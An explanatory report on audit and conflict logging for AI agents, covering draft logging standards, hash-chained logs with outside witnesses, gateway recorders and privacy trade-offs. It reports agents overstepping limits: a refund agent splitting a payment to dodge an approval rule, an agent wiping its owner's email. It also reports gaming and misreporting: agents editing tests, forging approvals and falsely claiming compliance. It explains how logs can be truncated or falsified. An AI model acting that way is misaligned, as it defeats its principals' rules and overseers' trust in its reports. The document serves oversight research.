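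Sato calls the declaration a statement of intent, not proof of it, but some of the draft's example policies rely on it to authorize actions. One allows a payment only if the agent gives "instruction" as its basis, and another allows an agent to close a booking only if it reports a confidence of at least 0.8. An agent can satisfy these conditions by writing the required value, which makes the declaration poorer evidence of why it acted. A reduced version for simple agents lets them omit the confidence score, and the software then records 0.5, which a careless reader could mistake for a real assessment.

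The draft also criticizes existing standards for not recording why an agent preferred one action to its alternatives, but its own format has no field for alternatives. When the component refuses an action, it sends the agent a list of currently permitted actions. The log entry for the refusal has no field for that list. A builder who adopts the format should store the list, since it shows which permitted options the agent had when it tried again.

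In the draft *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, B (2026) proposes that authorising software sign a record of every decision to allow or deny an action, whether or not the action follows. This is because an event log that records only actions that occur can't show refused requests or unused permissions.

Refusals can be important evidence about intent. Suppose that at 14:01 the refund agent had requested a single payment of $340 and the payment software had refused it for lack of approval. The shop's log of completed refunds would be unchanged, but a log of decisions would show the refusal of $340 followed by two approvals of $170 on the same complaint. That sequence would make it hard to argue that the agent had misunderstood the threshold. A record of an unused permission can also be informative. If the owner had approved the $340 and no payment followed, it would show that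 the customer was still waiting for the money.

B asks for an entry when a request enters any state that somebody may need to know about, such as waiting for approval. Without that entry, a gap in the log could mean either that the owner has not replied or that the agent never asked. Each record must also disclose what its signature covers, what evidence shows that the decision came before the action, whether the software that made the decision also enforces it, and how any deadline was calculated. The deadline requirement responds to a measurement reported on an IETF mailing list, in which a deadline cut off about three quarters of long-running work and made normal operation look like a series of violations.

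The draft sets requirements for a log but doesn't list its fields, so a programmer couldn't implement it directly as a format. B also acknowledges that it can't cover a system that never asks for permission. If an agent reaches the payment service without going through the authorising software, the decision log won't record what it did there.

The IETF may eventually produce something with more authority. A request to form an IETF working group, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, lists a data model for records among the things to standardise. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) updated a related proposal, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, in September, but it is also an individual draft.

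### Where the drafts misstate the law

Sharif presents Agent Audit Trail as a direct match for Article 12 and includes a compliance checklist. Several of its statements differ from the official text:

| Agent Audit Trail | The AI Act |
|---|---|
| Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards | Article 12(2) lists the three purposes of logging and mentions no standards |
| Article 12(1) sets minimum fields, such as the reference database | Article 12(3) sets them, and only for remote biometric identification |
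| Article 12 sets the six-month retention period | Articles 19(1) and 26(6) set it |
| Article 12(4) covers credit institutions | Article 12 has no fourth paragraph. Articles 19(2) and 26(6) deal with financial institutions |
| The duty takes effect in August 2026 | It applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The date was correct when Sharif published the first version in March, but the amendment was already in force when he published the revised version on 19 August. Other errors could mislead a builder about what to store. The checklist lists the agent's identifier, its version and the name of its model as the "reference database", but in Article 12 that term means the database against which a biometric system checks its input, such as a set of faces. The draft also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, but it covers logging.

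Sato's summary is loose in a different way. Sato writes that Article 12 requires a minimum record of the time period, the objects processed and the data used, which resembles the biometric list but omits its restriction to biometric systems. Sato also rates how well three versions of the format would satisfy Article 12, based largely on how hard it would be to suppress an entry, but Article 12 contains no such test. Sato labels these passages as information, not legal advice. The fields in both drafts may still be useful, but a compliance officer should work from the Act itself.

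### OpenTelemetry and the Singapore Consensus

Many software teams already collect operating data with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. Its conventions for generative AI represent a run as a tree of timed steps, called spans. One span covers an agent's invocation, and the spans beneath it cover calls to models and tools. Standard attributes name the agent, the conversation, the model and the tool. The versions published in 2025 were still under development and made recording messages and tool arguments optional, because these can contain sensitive data.

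For the shop, the tree would show that the coordinator called the refund agent, which then called the payment tool twice. This helps when several agents share a task. But the 2025 conventions had no standard attributes for who approved an action, why the agent chose it or which alternatives it rejected. The owner would have to define her own, and another company's software would not be able to interpret them. The proposal for an IETF working group mentions OpenTelemetry only as a possible implementer of a future standard.

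The principle of auditability has wider agreement than any logging format. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include it among ten principles for managing the risks of agents in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They place auditability under design and development, next to traceable identity and least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs). The Consensus describes itself as a scientific document, not a policy document, so it creates no legal duty. Its executive summary also cautions that practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched.

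### The second refund as a log entry

Agent Audit Trail is the easiest of the drafts to try out because it defines a complete record. The entry below is for the shop's second refund. The payment software writes it at 14:09, before any money moves. The hashes are shortened.

```json
{
  "record_id": "0b7e6c1a-2f4d-4c8e-9a3b-5d1f7e2c6a90",
  "timestamp": "2026-09-30T14:09:12.000Z",
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:refunds-2.shop.example",
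  "agent_version": "1.4.0",
  "session_id": "c2a9d1f4-77b0-4e35-8d16-3fe0a4b95c21",
  "action_type": "decision",
  "action_detail": {
    "decision_type": "approve",
    "policy_ref": "refund-rule-A",
    "alternatives_considered": 2,
    "reasoning_hash": "6b86b273...",
    "complaint_id": "57",
    "refund_usd": 170.00
  },
  "outcome": "success",
  "trust_level": "L2",
  "record_phase": "pre_execution",
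  "parent_record_id": "7d3f0e58-91c6-4b2a-a4d7-e80b6c15f932",
  "prev_hash": "ef2d127d...",
  "recording_component": "urn:gateway:payments.shop.example"
}
```

The complaint number and the amount are additions to the format. They are not mandatory fields, but checking Rule C, the limit on refunds for one complaint, requires both. Sharif's payment example puts the amount in a field meant for an action's estimated cost, which can also hold computing costs, so a separate field is safer. Software that follows the draft will preserve the added fields even if it doesn't recognise them. On a strict reading, both fields may repeat raw input, which the draft bars from its records, and a complaint number can be used to identify a customer.

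In an entry written before the action, "success" means only that the software allowed the refund to proceed. A second entry has to confirm that the payment went through.

A small organisation outside the high-risk category has little reason to wait for a finished standard. It can start with what its software already records, log refusals as well as actions, and add the fields its own rules require, using plain names that a program could later convert. A provider of a high-risk system should also follow the two official standards as they develop, since the European one is meant to carry the presumption of conformity.

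The table compares the formats by the contents of a decision record, using VDE's outline for ISO/IEC 24970 and the 2025 conventions for OpenTelemetry. Every format lacks some fields, including a dedicated field for a conflict between two instructions.

| Format | Action | Authority | Reason | Rejected alternatives | Conflicts | Delegating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | Events and errors, with no fixed schema | User ID, where privacy permits | Left to the builder | Left to the builder | Left to the builder | Left to the builder |
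| Agent Audit Trail | Yes, with tool parameters as a hash | Optional policy reference | Hash only | Number only, unless a person overrides the agent | No field | In the delegating agent's records only |
| Intent Declaration Primitive | Yes, both requested and executed | Identifier of the agent's credential | Yes, as a category and text | No field | No field | Through the credential, if it lists the chain of delegation |
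| Signed Decision Records | Decision to allow or deny, with no list of fields | The signed decision | No field | No field | No field | No field |
| OpenTelemetry | Yes, with tool arguments optional | No field | No field | No field | No field | Through the tree of steps, if it covers both agents |

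## Keeping the record complete and unaltered

A log in any of these formats is useful as evidence only if it is complete and its entries are unchanged. Cryptography can reveal a changed entry, but finding a missing one also requires comparing the log with something outside it.

### Four levels of integrity

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record on a scale from 0 to 3:

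| Level | How it works | What the reviewer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | Anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign | The honesty of everyone with access |
| 1. Append-only | The storage accepts new entries but refuses to delete or reorder old ones | The storage working as designed |
| 2. Hash-chained | Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so a change breaks the links that follow | Arithmetic that anyone can repeat |
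| 3. Signed | The writer adds a digital signature, made with a secret key and checked with a public one | The secrecy of the key |

An ordinary database table is at level 0. Of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

A higher level doesn't automatically include the lower ones. A hash chain kept in an ordinary file, for example, lacks append-only storage's protection against deletion. With append-only storage, though, a reviewer has to trust the device, because the security of "write only" appliances depends on correct operation, as Crosby and Wallach put it in their slides. They set out to remove this weakness in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). The safest design combines all three protections.

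Protection also has to begin when the software writes the entry. If the shop owner signs last month's log today, the signature makes later changes detectable but can't show whether anyone changed the log before today.

### A three-entry chain

Take again the case in which the payment software logs a refused refund of $340 at 14:01, then the two refunds of $170. Real systems usually compute the hashes with a function such as SHA-256, which is too laborious to work by hand. A toy version shows the principle. For each entry, add the time written as a number, the amount, the complaint number, and 1 for a payment or 0 for a refusal. Call the total *m*. Then add seven times the previous hash and keep the last three digits:

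$$h_i = (7\,h_{i-1} + m_i) \bmod 1000, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

| Entry | Time | Complaint | Amount | Outcome | *m* | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01 | 57 | $340 | refused | 1798 | 7 × 0 + 1798 = 1798 | 798 |
| 2 | 14:02 | 57 | $170 | paid | 1630 | 7 × 798 + 1630 = 7216 | 216 |
| 3 | 14:09 | 57 | $170 | paid | 1637 | 7 × 216 + 1637 = 3149 | 149 |

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, built a small software library with the same design. It hashes each entry together with the previous hash, using SHA-256, and starts the chain from the fixed word "GENESIS". A checking function recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the position of the first mismatch.

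Suppose somebody changes the complaint number in entry 2 from 57 to 58, so that the refunds seem to settle two different complaints. The total *m* becomes 1631 and the recomputed hash becomes 217, but the log still has 216, so the check fails at entry 2. Correcting the stored hash to 217 moves the failure to entry 3, where 7 × 217 + 1637 = 3156 gives a hash of 156 instead of the logged 149.

The toy hash is too weak for real use because many different entries have the same three digits. Nobody has found a practical way to produce two different entries with the same SHA-256 hash.

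### Why the chain needs a witness

Anyone who controls the whole chain can recalculate all of it. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article on an open-source logging package by Brian Kuan, explains that, as a result, an organisation that holds its own chain can show that no entry changed after the chain was sealed, but can't show that every entry is there.

In the shop's log, the most revealing entry is the refusal at 14:01. If someone deletes it and recalculates the chain, the two remaining entries have the hashes 630 and 047. Every link is correct, so a reviewer who sees only this file has no reason to suspect a deletion. Signatures don't help if the organisation that removed the entry also holds the signing key.

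A witness, meaning a party outside the operator's control, closes this gap by regularly storing the number of entries and the latest hash. If the witness received "3 entries, 149" at 14:10, a later log with only two entries, ending in hash 047, can't be the same log. If the log has grown to 500 entries by the time of the review, the reviewer recalculates the first three hashes and checks that the third is still 149. The witness never sees a customer's name or an amount, so using one reveals little private information.

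The comparison shows that the log has changed, but it can't restore the missing entry. The witness must also be independent of the operator, because a witness run by the shop itself wouldn't convince anyone outside it. Kuan has an interest in the argument because he hopes to fund his work by selling a witness service, but the arithmetic is correct regardless.

Crosby and Wallach require an untrusted logger to be able to prove to auditors that each entry is still present and that the current log agrees with the version they saw before. Their design arranges the hashes in a tree, so the number of steps in a check grows with the logarithm of the log's length. A check on a log of a million entries takes about 20 steps, while a simple hash chain could need a million.

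Ojewale and colleagues write that recalculating the chain also confirms that nobody has cut the log short. This is true only if the reviewer knows where the log should end, since a chain without its last entry still passes the check. Anchoring the log with an outside timestamping service, as they suggest, would supply that information.

If the witness stores the two numbers only once a day, up to a day of entries has no outside protection. The shop could shorten that gap by sending the numbers after every refund, since they take up almost no space. No witness can guarantee that what a recorder writes is true after somebody has taken control of it, which is why Crosby and Wallach promise protection only for earlier entries.

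### Why the recorder should sit outside the agent

The witness can protect only entries that exist. If the agent writes its own event log, it can omit or misreport events, by mistake or dishonestly, and the chain will preserve the flawed log. The recorder therefore belongs between the agent and its tools, where it receives each call whether or not the agent reports it.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes such a recorder, the firewall that Nian and colleagues cite. A library in the client software intercepts each tool call, pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate gateway. The gateway searches them for 22 patterns associated with attacks or leaks, applies the organisation's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis signs each record and links it to the previous one, so blocked attempts also leave evidence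 at level 3.

The median delay of 8.3 milliseconds comes from 1,000 consecutive calls through Aegis on a local installation. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 for 99%. A gateway on a distant server would take longer. The paper lists extraction, the trip to the gateway, classification and policy checks as part of the timing, but doesn't mention writing the record to disk. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a recorder built into the operating system, reports that adding a record to its hash chain takes 0.73 microseconds and that a write that survives a restart takes about a millisecond. Its design postponed the durable write to save time. For a shop, a record that survives a crash is worth an extra millisecond per refund.

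Aegis raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a known attack. The rate could be higher for a business whose agents search databases all day, and might be close to zero for one whose agents mostly issue refunds. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that its developers assembled from known techniques. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weak evidence of how Aegis would handle unfamiliar attacks.

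Neither result concerns departures from a principal's intent. Aegis would probably have let both $170 refunds through, because nothing in them resembles an attack, and an Aegis policy is a template for the contents of a single call, so it wouldn't add them together. But Aegis would have kept the full arguments of each call, and a reviewer could have added up the refunds later.

A recorder in this position doesn't record why the agent made a call, what the payment service did after receiving it, or any calls made outside the client software it monitors. Aegis also identifies the agent that made a call more reliably than the agents or people who delegated the task.

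Moving the recorder deeper into the computer changes what it can capture. The system in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), also called AEGIS but unrelated to the other system of that name, records requests to the core of the operating system and keeps a tamper-evident ledger on a central verifier. It can record file access and network connections by any program, but a record of a network connection doesn't show that the agent issued a "refund of $170 on complaint 57". A builder who can run both kinds of recorder should use the tool-level record to understand what the agent did and the lower-level one to check that nothing is missing.

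The best way to test whether a log is complete is to compare it with a count kept by someone else. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for enforcing signed permissions, plans to compare the calls that reach the outside service with the records in the log while deliberately restarting the recorder and interrupting the service that makes decisions. Its target is a 100% match, and it treats any gap as a defect. This test is still only planned, but the shop owner can apply the same idea by checking that every refund on her bank statement has an entry in the log. The statement won't help her find a refusal missing from the log, because a refusal moves no money.

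Even a complete log may not show how its entries are connected. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), which tested how well reviewers could identify the agent behind an incident, found that the amount and local detail of records were not enough to establish causes. To identify the agent reliably, reviewers needed evidence linking an agent's authority, the recipient of its message, the first use of that authority and the eventual consequence.

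### What survives when the log is missing

Sometimes a reviewer has only the text that the agents produced, for example because somebody copied it into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested a way of recovering authorship from such text, called implicit execution tracing. It depends on preparation. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token, a word or part of a word, from a list of weighted options. Each agent receives a secret key that slightly shifts those weights, leaving a statistical pattern in its text. An auditor who holds the keys then scores stretches of the text against every agent:

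$$f(t,a)=\frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1}x_j(a)$$

Here *x*ⱼ(*a*) measures how well token *j* fits the key of agent *a*, and *w* is the length of the stretch, 64 tokens in the main tests. The agent with the highest score is the likely author, and a lasting change in the scores suggests that another agent took over.

With four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to the same task, scored 74% to 84%. Language models asked to work out authorship from the text alone scored below 33%.

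Finding the agent responsible for a failure is much harder. The researchers used transcripts of failed tasks in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. With the agents' names intact, a language model identified the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases, depending on how it searched the transcript. When the researchers removed the names, accuracy fell to 21.5% to 24.5% with tracing and 0% to 4.2% without it. Even with tracing, the model found the decisive mistake in only 4% to 15% of these transcripts.

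The search for failures used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and a current model might do better. Its accuracy of less than one in four is too low for assigning blame, but its results can help investigators decide where to look first.

Tracing also recovers much less than a log contains. If the shop had only the final letter to the customer, tracing might show that the refund agent wrote the paragraph about the payments and the coordinator wrote the apology. It couldn't reveal the refusal at 14:01 unless the letter mentioned it. The method requires control over how the model selects its words, which a firm that rents a model may not have. Rewriting the text weakens the pattern, and translating it into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points.

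### What privacy measures cost a reviewer

The most complete record is also the most intrusive. A transcript of the complaint may contain the customer's address, her bank details and an account of her ruined wedding. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation should hold no more personal data than its purpose requires, a principle called data minimisation. Nian and colleagues acknowledge in *Auditable Agents* that full audit records can conflict with this principle, but they don't establish which privacy measures leave a record good enough for an audit. The builder has to choose measures field by field, taking into account how each would limit an audit.

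Redaction removes sensitive details before storage. Kuan's package searches for common formats of secrets and personal data, which works better for card numbers than for a sentence that identifies someone by her circumstances. If the software replaces every name with the same placeholder, a reviewer can't tell whether two refunds went to one customer, and so can't check the weekly limit per customer. A consistent substitute, such as "customer 118", lets the reviewer check the limit, although anyone with the list of substitutes can still identify the customer. Redaction did little harm to implicit tracing, which lost noticeable accuracy in only two of nine settings, both with six agents.

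Storing a hash in place of the content hides more. Equal inputs give equal hashes, so a reviewer could still match two refunds on the same complaint. But hashes of amounts can't be added up, so the reviewer couldn't check whether the refunds broke the rule limiting their total. Hashing an amount also protects little, because there are so few possible amounts that someone could hash them all and find the match. The shop should therefore keep amounts and complaint numbers readable and store a hash only in place of the customer's letter. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a division much like the one in Agent Audit Trail, but with redacted summaries beside the hashes. The reviewer then needs permission to see the full records, which takes time, but no information is lost as long as those records exist.

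Some systems have a legal minimum retention period of six months, but a split refund might come to light only when an accountant prepares the annual accounts. Deleting an old letter from an entry in the chain would break the hash. If the shop stores the letter separately and keeps only its hash in the chain, it can delete the letter and the chain will still pass the check. A later reviewer will then know that a letter existed but not that it asked for $340. Before deleting the letter, the shop can have a person confirm the sum owed and store that figure in a separate field. Ojewale and colleagues also recommend recording the retention policy in the log, so that a reviewer can distinguish a scheduled deletion from an unexplained loss.

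### An intact record can still be false

Suppose the refund agent had itself entered complaint number 58 for the second payment. The software would have included the false number in the hash, the witness would have stored the result, and every later check would have succeeded. An intact record proves only that nobody changed the entries after the software sealed them, so it can still contain entries that were false from the start. To find the error, the reviewer would have to compare the entry with the complaints software, which had numbered the customer's letter 57.

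## Logging conflicts, and reading a conflict log

A conflict log should record that the refund agent had to choose between a deadline and an approval rule. An event log can be complete, unaltered and accurate and still omit that choice. None of the draft formats for agent logs has a field for it, so a builder has to design the entry.

### Four kinds of conflict

Instructions from a single principal can contradict each other. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a specification for recognising palindromes told the agent to ignore case and punctuation, but one test passed only if the program rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agent was told to follow the specification, get every test to pass and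 leave the test file alone, but no program could both meet the specification and pass every test.

Two people can also want different things from one agent. In the procurement experiments of *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, a note from the legal department required certified vendors, while a manager with a tight budget asked the agent to save money. *Trilemma* (2026) simulated a different case, in which five employees each handed their work to their own agent. When the agents were told to keep something confidential, the share that avoided deceiving anyone fell from 38% to about 20%. A conflict log that every agent can read would make this worse, because an honest entry would reveal the secret. Each agent should write to a log that only its own principal and the reviewer can open.

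A goal conflicts with a rule when the agent can't fully reach the goal without breaking the rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 such scenarios, set in seven invented organisations with staff directories, internal documents and office chat. In each, a user hands over a task and leaves. One task might include a payment that still lacks a signature, and the best an honest agent can do is finish the rest and report back. When 12 openly available models were told to keep going until the work was done, they broke a rule in an internal document in 43.6% of runs. They broke the same rule in 8.5% of runs when the user stated it in the task. In 98.3% of the document violations, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool, so the agents had rarely missed the document. A log entry should therefore record where each instruction came from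 as well as its content.

Agents can work against each other even when each follows its own instructions. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft still in progress, describes five forms of conflict in telecoms networks. Two demands may be incompatible, such as a maximum of 5 Mbps and a minimum of 8 Mbps for the same mobile cell. Two demands may instead require a trade-off, such as more bandwidth and lower cost. Two agents may change the same equipment, so that the result depends on which acts first. One agent's action may undo the effect of another's elsewhere, as when a power-saving feature cancels the benefit of tilting an antenna. An agent may also conflict with a fixed setting or built-in rule, in which case there is no other agent to negotiate with.

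Anyone who compares the instructions can usually spot an outright contradiction. Conflicts of degree, and cases where one agent undoes what another has done, often appear only when the system is running, so neither agent could log them when it acted. For example, one of a shop's agents might send a customer a replacement while another refunds the price. Software that compares all actions on the same complaint would have to log the conflict afterwards.

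### The fields of an entry

A useful entry records which instructions, rules or people conflicted, what options the agent had, which one it chose, on whose authority it chose, and whether it asked a human. The entry also needs a time, the name of its writer and a key, such as the complaint number, so that a reviewer can match it with the event log.

The entries below are for the version of the shop case in which the payment software refused a single $340 refund at 14:01. A candid refund agent could have written the first entry at 14:02, before paying anything. The payment software could have written the second by itself at 14:09.

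| Field | Agent's entry, 14:02 | Software's entry, 14:09 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Complaint 57, $340 owed | Complaint 57 |
| Sources in conflict | Owner's task: clear the complaints by Friday. Owner's rule: ask before any refund above $200 | Request for $340 refused at 14:01. Requests for $170 allowed at 14:02 and 14:09 |
| Options | Wait for the owner; pay $170 and ask about the rest; pay $170 twice | Unknown |
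| Choice | Pay $170 twice | Payments now equal the refused amount |
| Authority | Agent's own reading: the rule applies to each payment separately | Rule A, checked for each payment |
| Human asked | No | No request for approval on file |

The owner should look first at the authority field, which shows that the agent had neither a decision from her nor a rule on whether deadlines or approvals come first, and relied on its own reading of the threshold. If the field offers a few fixed values, such as "principal's decision", "written rule" and "agent's judgement", she can filter for the last and find every case in which an agent settled a conflict alone. The options field is nearly as useful because it shows that the agent had considered waiting.

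### A case from *Agents of Chaos*

An entry should also show which human the agent asked. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe an agent that got a person's approval twice and still damaged its owner's property. In February 2026 they ran agents with email, chat and almost unlimited control of their own machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

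A researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent belonging to another researcher, Chris, to keep a fictional password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. Natalie approved, and did so again when Ash checked with her a second time. Ash then wiped its email setup, and Chris had to reinstall it.

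Ash claimed that the secret was gone, but Chris found the email still in the online mailbox. The next day he asked for a summary of the previous day. Ash published a long post on a social network for agents that presented the episode as confirmation that it could refuse harmful requests.

A log entry for this action would need to name the person who approved it and the source of their authority, because Natalie had no authority over Chris's email. The case also shows that an agent can volunteer a long account and still get the main fact wrong. It doesn't show how common this is, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and had ignored advice against letting outsiders talk to such agents. They claim only that Ash's behaviour is consistent with a tension between secrecy and obedience, not that Ash actually weighed one against the other.

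### Entries that don't depend on the agent

An agent's own log entry can include options and reasons that no other program can access, but it exists only if the agent writes it. Other software can create a less detailed entry whenever it refuses a permission, grants an exception, receives no answer to a request for approval, or tells a stopped agent to continue.

The scenarios of Lee and colleagues suggest how much a log of blocks and exceptions would catch. Five of their 18 office tools had an emergency option for bypassing a blocked procedure, and the option always required a reason. A language model classified 178 violations from the transcripts. In 52 (29%), the agent was blocked and then used an exception that didn't apply. The log would have included all 52 without any help from the agent. The other 126 violations happened in other ways, and some may not have appeared in it.

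An agent's stated reason for an override is less reliable than the record that the override happened. One model, Muse Glimmer 30B, had to file a regulatory return that still lacked the finance chief's signature. It falsely noted that he had approved the return by email, then used the override to file it. The software should store the block and the override as events, and the reason as the agent's claim. If the reason mentions an approval, a reviewer should ask the person who supposedly gave it.

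A record of refusals also omits conflicts that an agent settles before it requests anything. If the refund agent had started with two payments of $170, the payment software would not have refused either one. The agent's transcript may show such conflicts. In the procurement experiments, the agents' reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of more than 6,000 violations. The share with no mention ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% by model, and two of the most compliant models had the highest shares. Agents in *Unfinished-Bench* wrote down the rule before breaking it in 87 of 98 classified document violations. Software could search transcripts for mentions of a rule and open a log entry for each. Many entries would be false alarms, because agents that obey a rule mention it too, and the search only works if the organisation keeps the model's reasoning.

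### What a conflict log shows well

A single entry may lead to an investigation, but many entries about the same two rules usually point to a problem with the rules. Suppose the shop's log has 40 entries in a month, and 31 record a conflict between the Friday deadline and the approval rule. The owner can see that she should either give the agents more time or name a deputy who can approve refunds, without having to establish anyone's motives. If the authority field shows that the agents settled 28 of the 31 themselves, she also learns that they have been making a decision she meant to keep for herself.

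The repair can be a single sentence. After their main experiment, Ozer and Nti added one to the coding tasks, stating that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it. Seven models then completed 280 runs without cheating, although five of them had previously cheated in 65% to 100% of runs. This test was exploratory, and the researchers knew which sentence to add because they had planted the contradiction themselves. An owner has to find the contradiction first, and repeated conflict entries are a good place to look.

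*Conflict as Telemetry for Illegible AI* (LaPosta, 2026) proposes that organisations treat recurring conflict as an early warning that staff can no longer explain how their agents reach decisions. LaPosta counts repeated escalations, reversals, requests for exceptions, rework and rounds of blame as conflict, so much of the conflict would be among the people around an agent. In the proposed procedure, a team chooses a workflow where conflict keeps recurring and maps its decisions across people, tools and models. The team looks for steps that nobody can explain or that nobody owns, traces them to particular people and documents, and updates the tests, instructions and review points.

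The one-page proposal reports no results, but it names outcomes that a trial could measure, including how long staff take to explain a decision and how often the same conflict returns. According to the abstract on the publisher's site, the method has failed if explanation time hasn't fallen by 30% after two rounds. The printed page has a looser criterion, under which a team should reconsider only if the time hasn't changed at all. LaPosta expects the method to work poorly where a shortage of resources causes the conflict. That could apply to the shop if the owner is too busy to answer requests, because a better map of her decisions won't give her more time.

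### How often agents disclose their own violations

These uses rely on the assumption that the logged conflicts resemble the ones that occurred. Lee and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence against that assumption. Their classifying model also sorted the final reports that followed the 178 violations. In the table, "disclosed" includes reports that justified the violation, and "action only" means the agent described what it did without calling it a violation.

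| Model | Violations | Disclosed | Action only | Falsely claimed compliance | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next | 20 | 13 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
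| Qwen 3.8 27B | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 178 | 67 | 49 | 60 | 2 |

Agents disclosed 38% of the violations and falsely claimed compliance after 34%. Complete omission was rare. The 49 reports in the "action only" column may all be accurate, but a reviewer can't learn from them that the agent broke a rule.

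The first six models in the table broke rules far more often than the other six and disclosed a smaller share of their violations. They disclosed 24 of 119 (20%), while the other six disclosed 43 of 59 (73%). The sample contains only violations that occurred when the software pressed the agent to finish, and it includes no commercial models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The agents also had no way to ask anyone for approval, and agents that can ask could report violations differently.

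*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a security incident in which unwanted code ran during a routine data task in 62 of 90 trials. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded the runs. Agents expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of the 62 trials, but only 13 final reports mentioned the issue. Three of those 13 denied that the code had run, although the monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs in those trials. Nobody had asked for a security report, so some agents may have left the issue out as irrelevant to the task, but that would not explain the false denials.

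In *The Agent Knew* (2026), two Claude models never cheated in the coding tasks with contradictory tests. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 65% to 86% of runs, either by editing the tests or by writing code that made an exception for the contradictory one. They recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly disclosed it in 27%. The paper also found false reports after unauthorised actions, at rates that differed widely between models. An owner who keeps only the final messages would have no record of most of the conflicts in these transcripts.

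Giving the agent a form with a space for unresolved matters helps only partly. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested this on reports of ordinary work, where no rule was at stake. GPT-5.6 Sol received 100 logs in which a query had never returned its results, along with a question that only those results could answer, and had to answer and attach a structured record. When the form had a space for open items, the model mentioned the missing results in 29 records, compared with 5 when the form had only a list of findings. But in 71 of the 100 longer forms, it stated that nothing remained open.

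A second run gave almost the same figures. The gap appeared in 30 records, all for answers that already mentioned it, and in none of the records for the 70 answers that left it out. The model could detect the gap, since it had identified missing data in every log when asked directly. Rocchia tested one model in one situation, using a form from his own software that was nine times as long as the one he compared it with. Even so, an entry of "no conflicts" is a claim by the agent, and software should check it against events such as a query without a result or a refused payment.

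### Training models to confess

If a form isn't enough, a developer can train the model to disclose departures from its instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model gives its main answer and then, when asked, writes a confession. In the confession, the model lists the stated and implied instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

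OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As worded, that is a share of all answers, not of violations. If, hypothetically, the model had broken instructions in a quarter of its answers, it would have left about 18% of those violations unconfessed. That would still be much better than the reports in *Unfinished-Bench*, though the tasks and models were different.

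One experiment used a weak model to judge both answers and confessions. The model in training had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by putting a false word count after each sentence. Its confessions still became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every failure. According to OpenAI, this happened because a model can more easily show how it cheated than construct a convincing denial.

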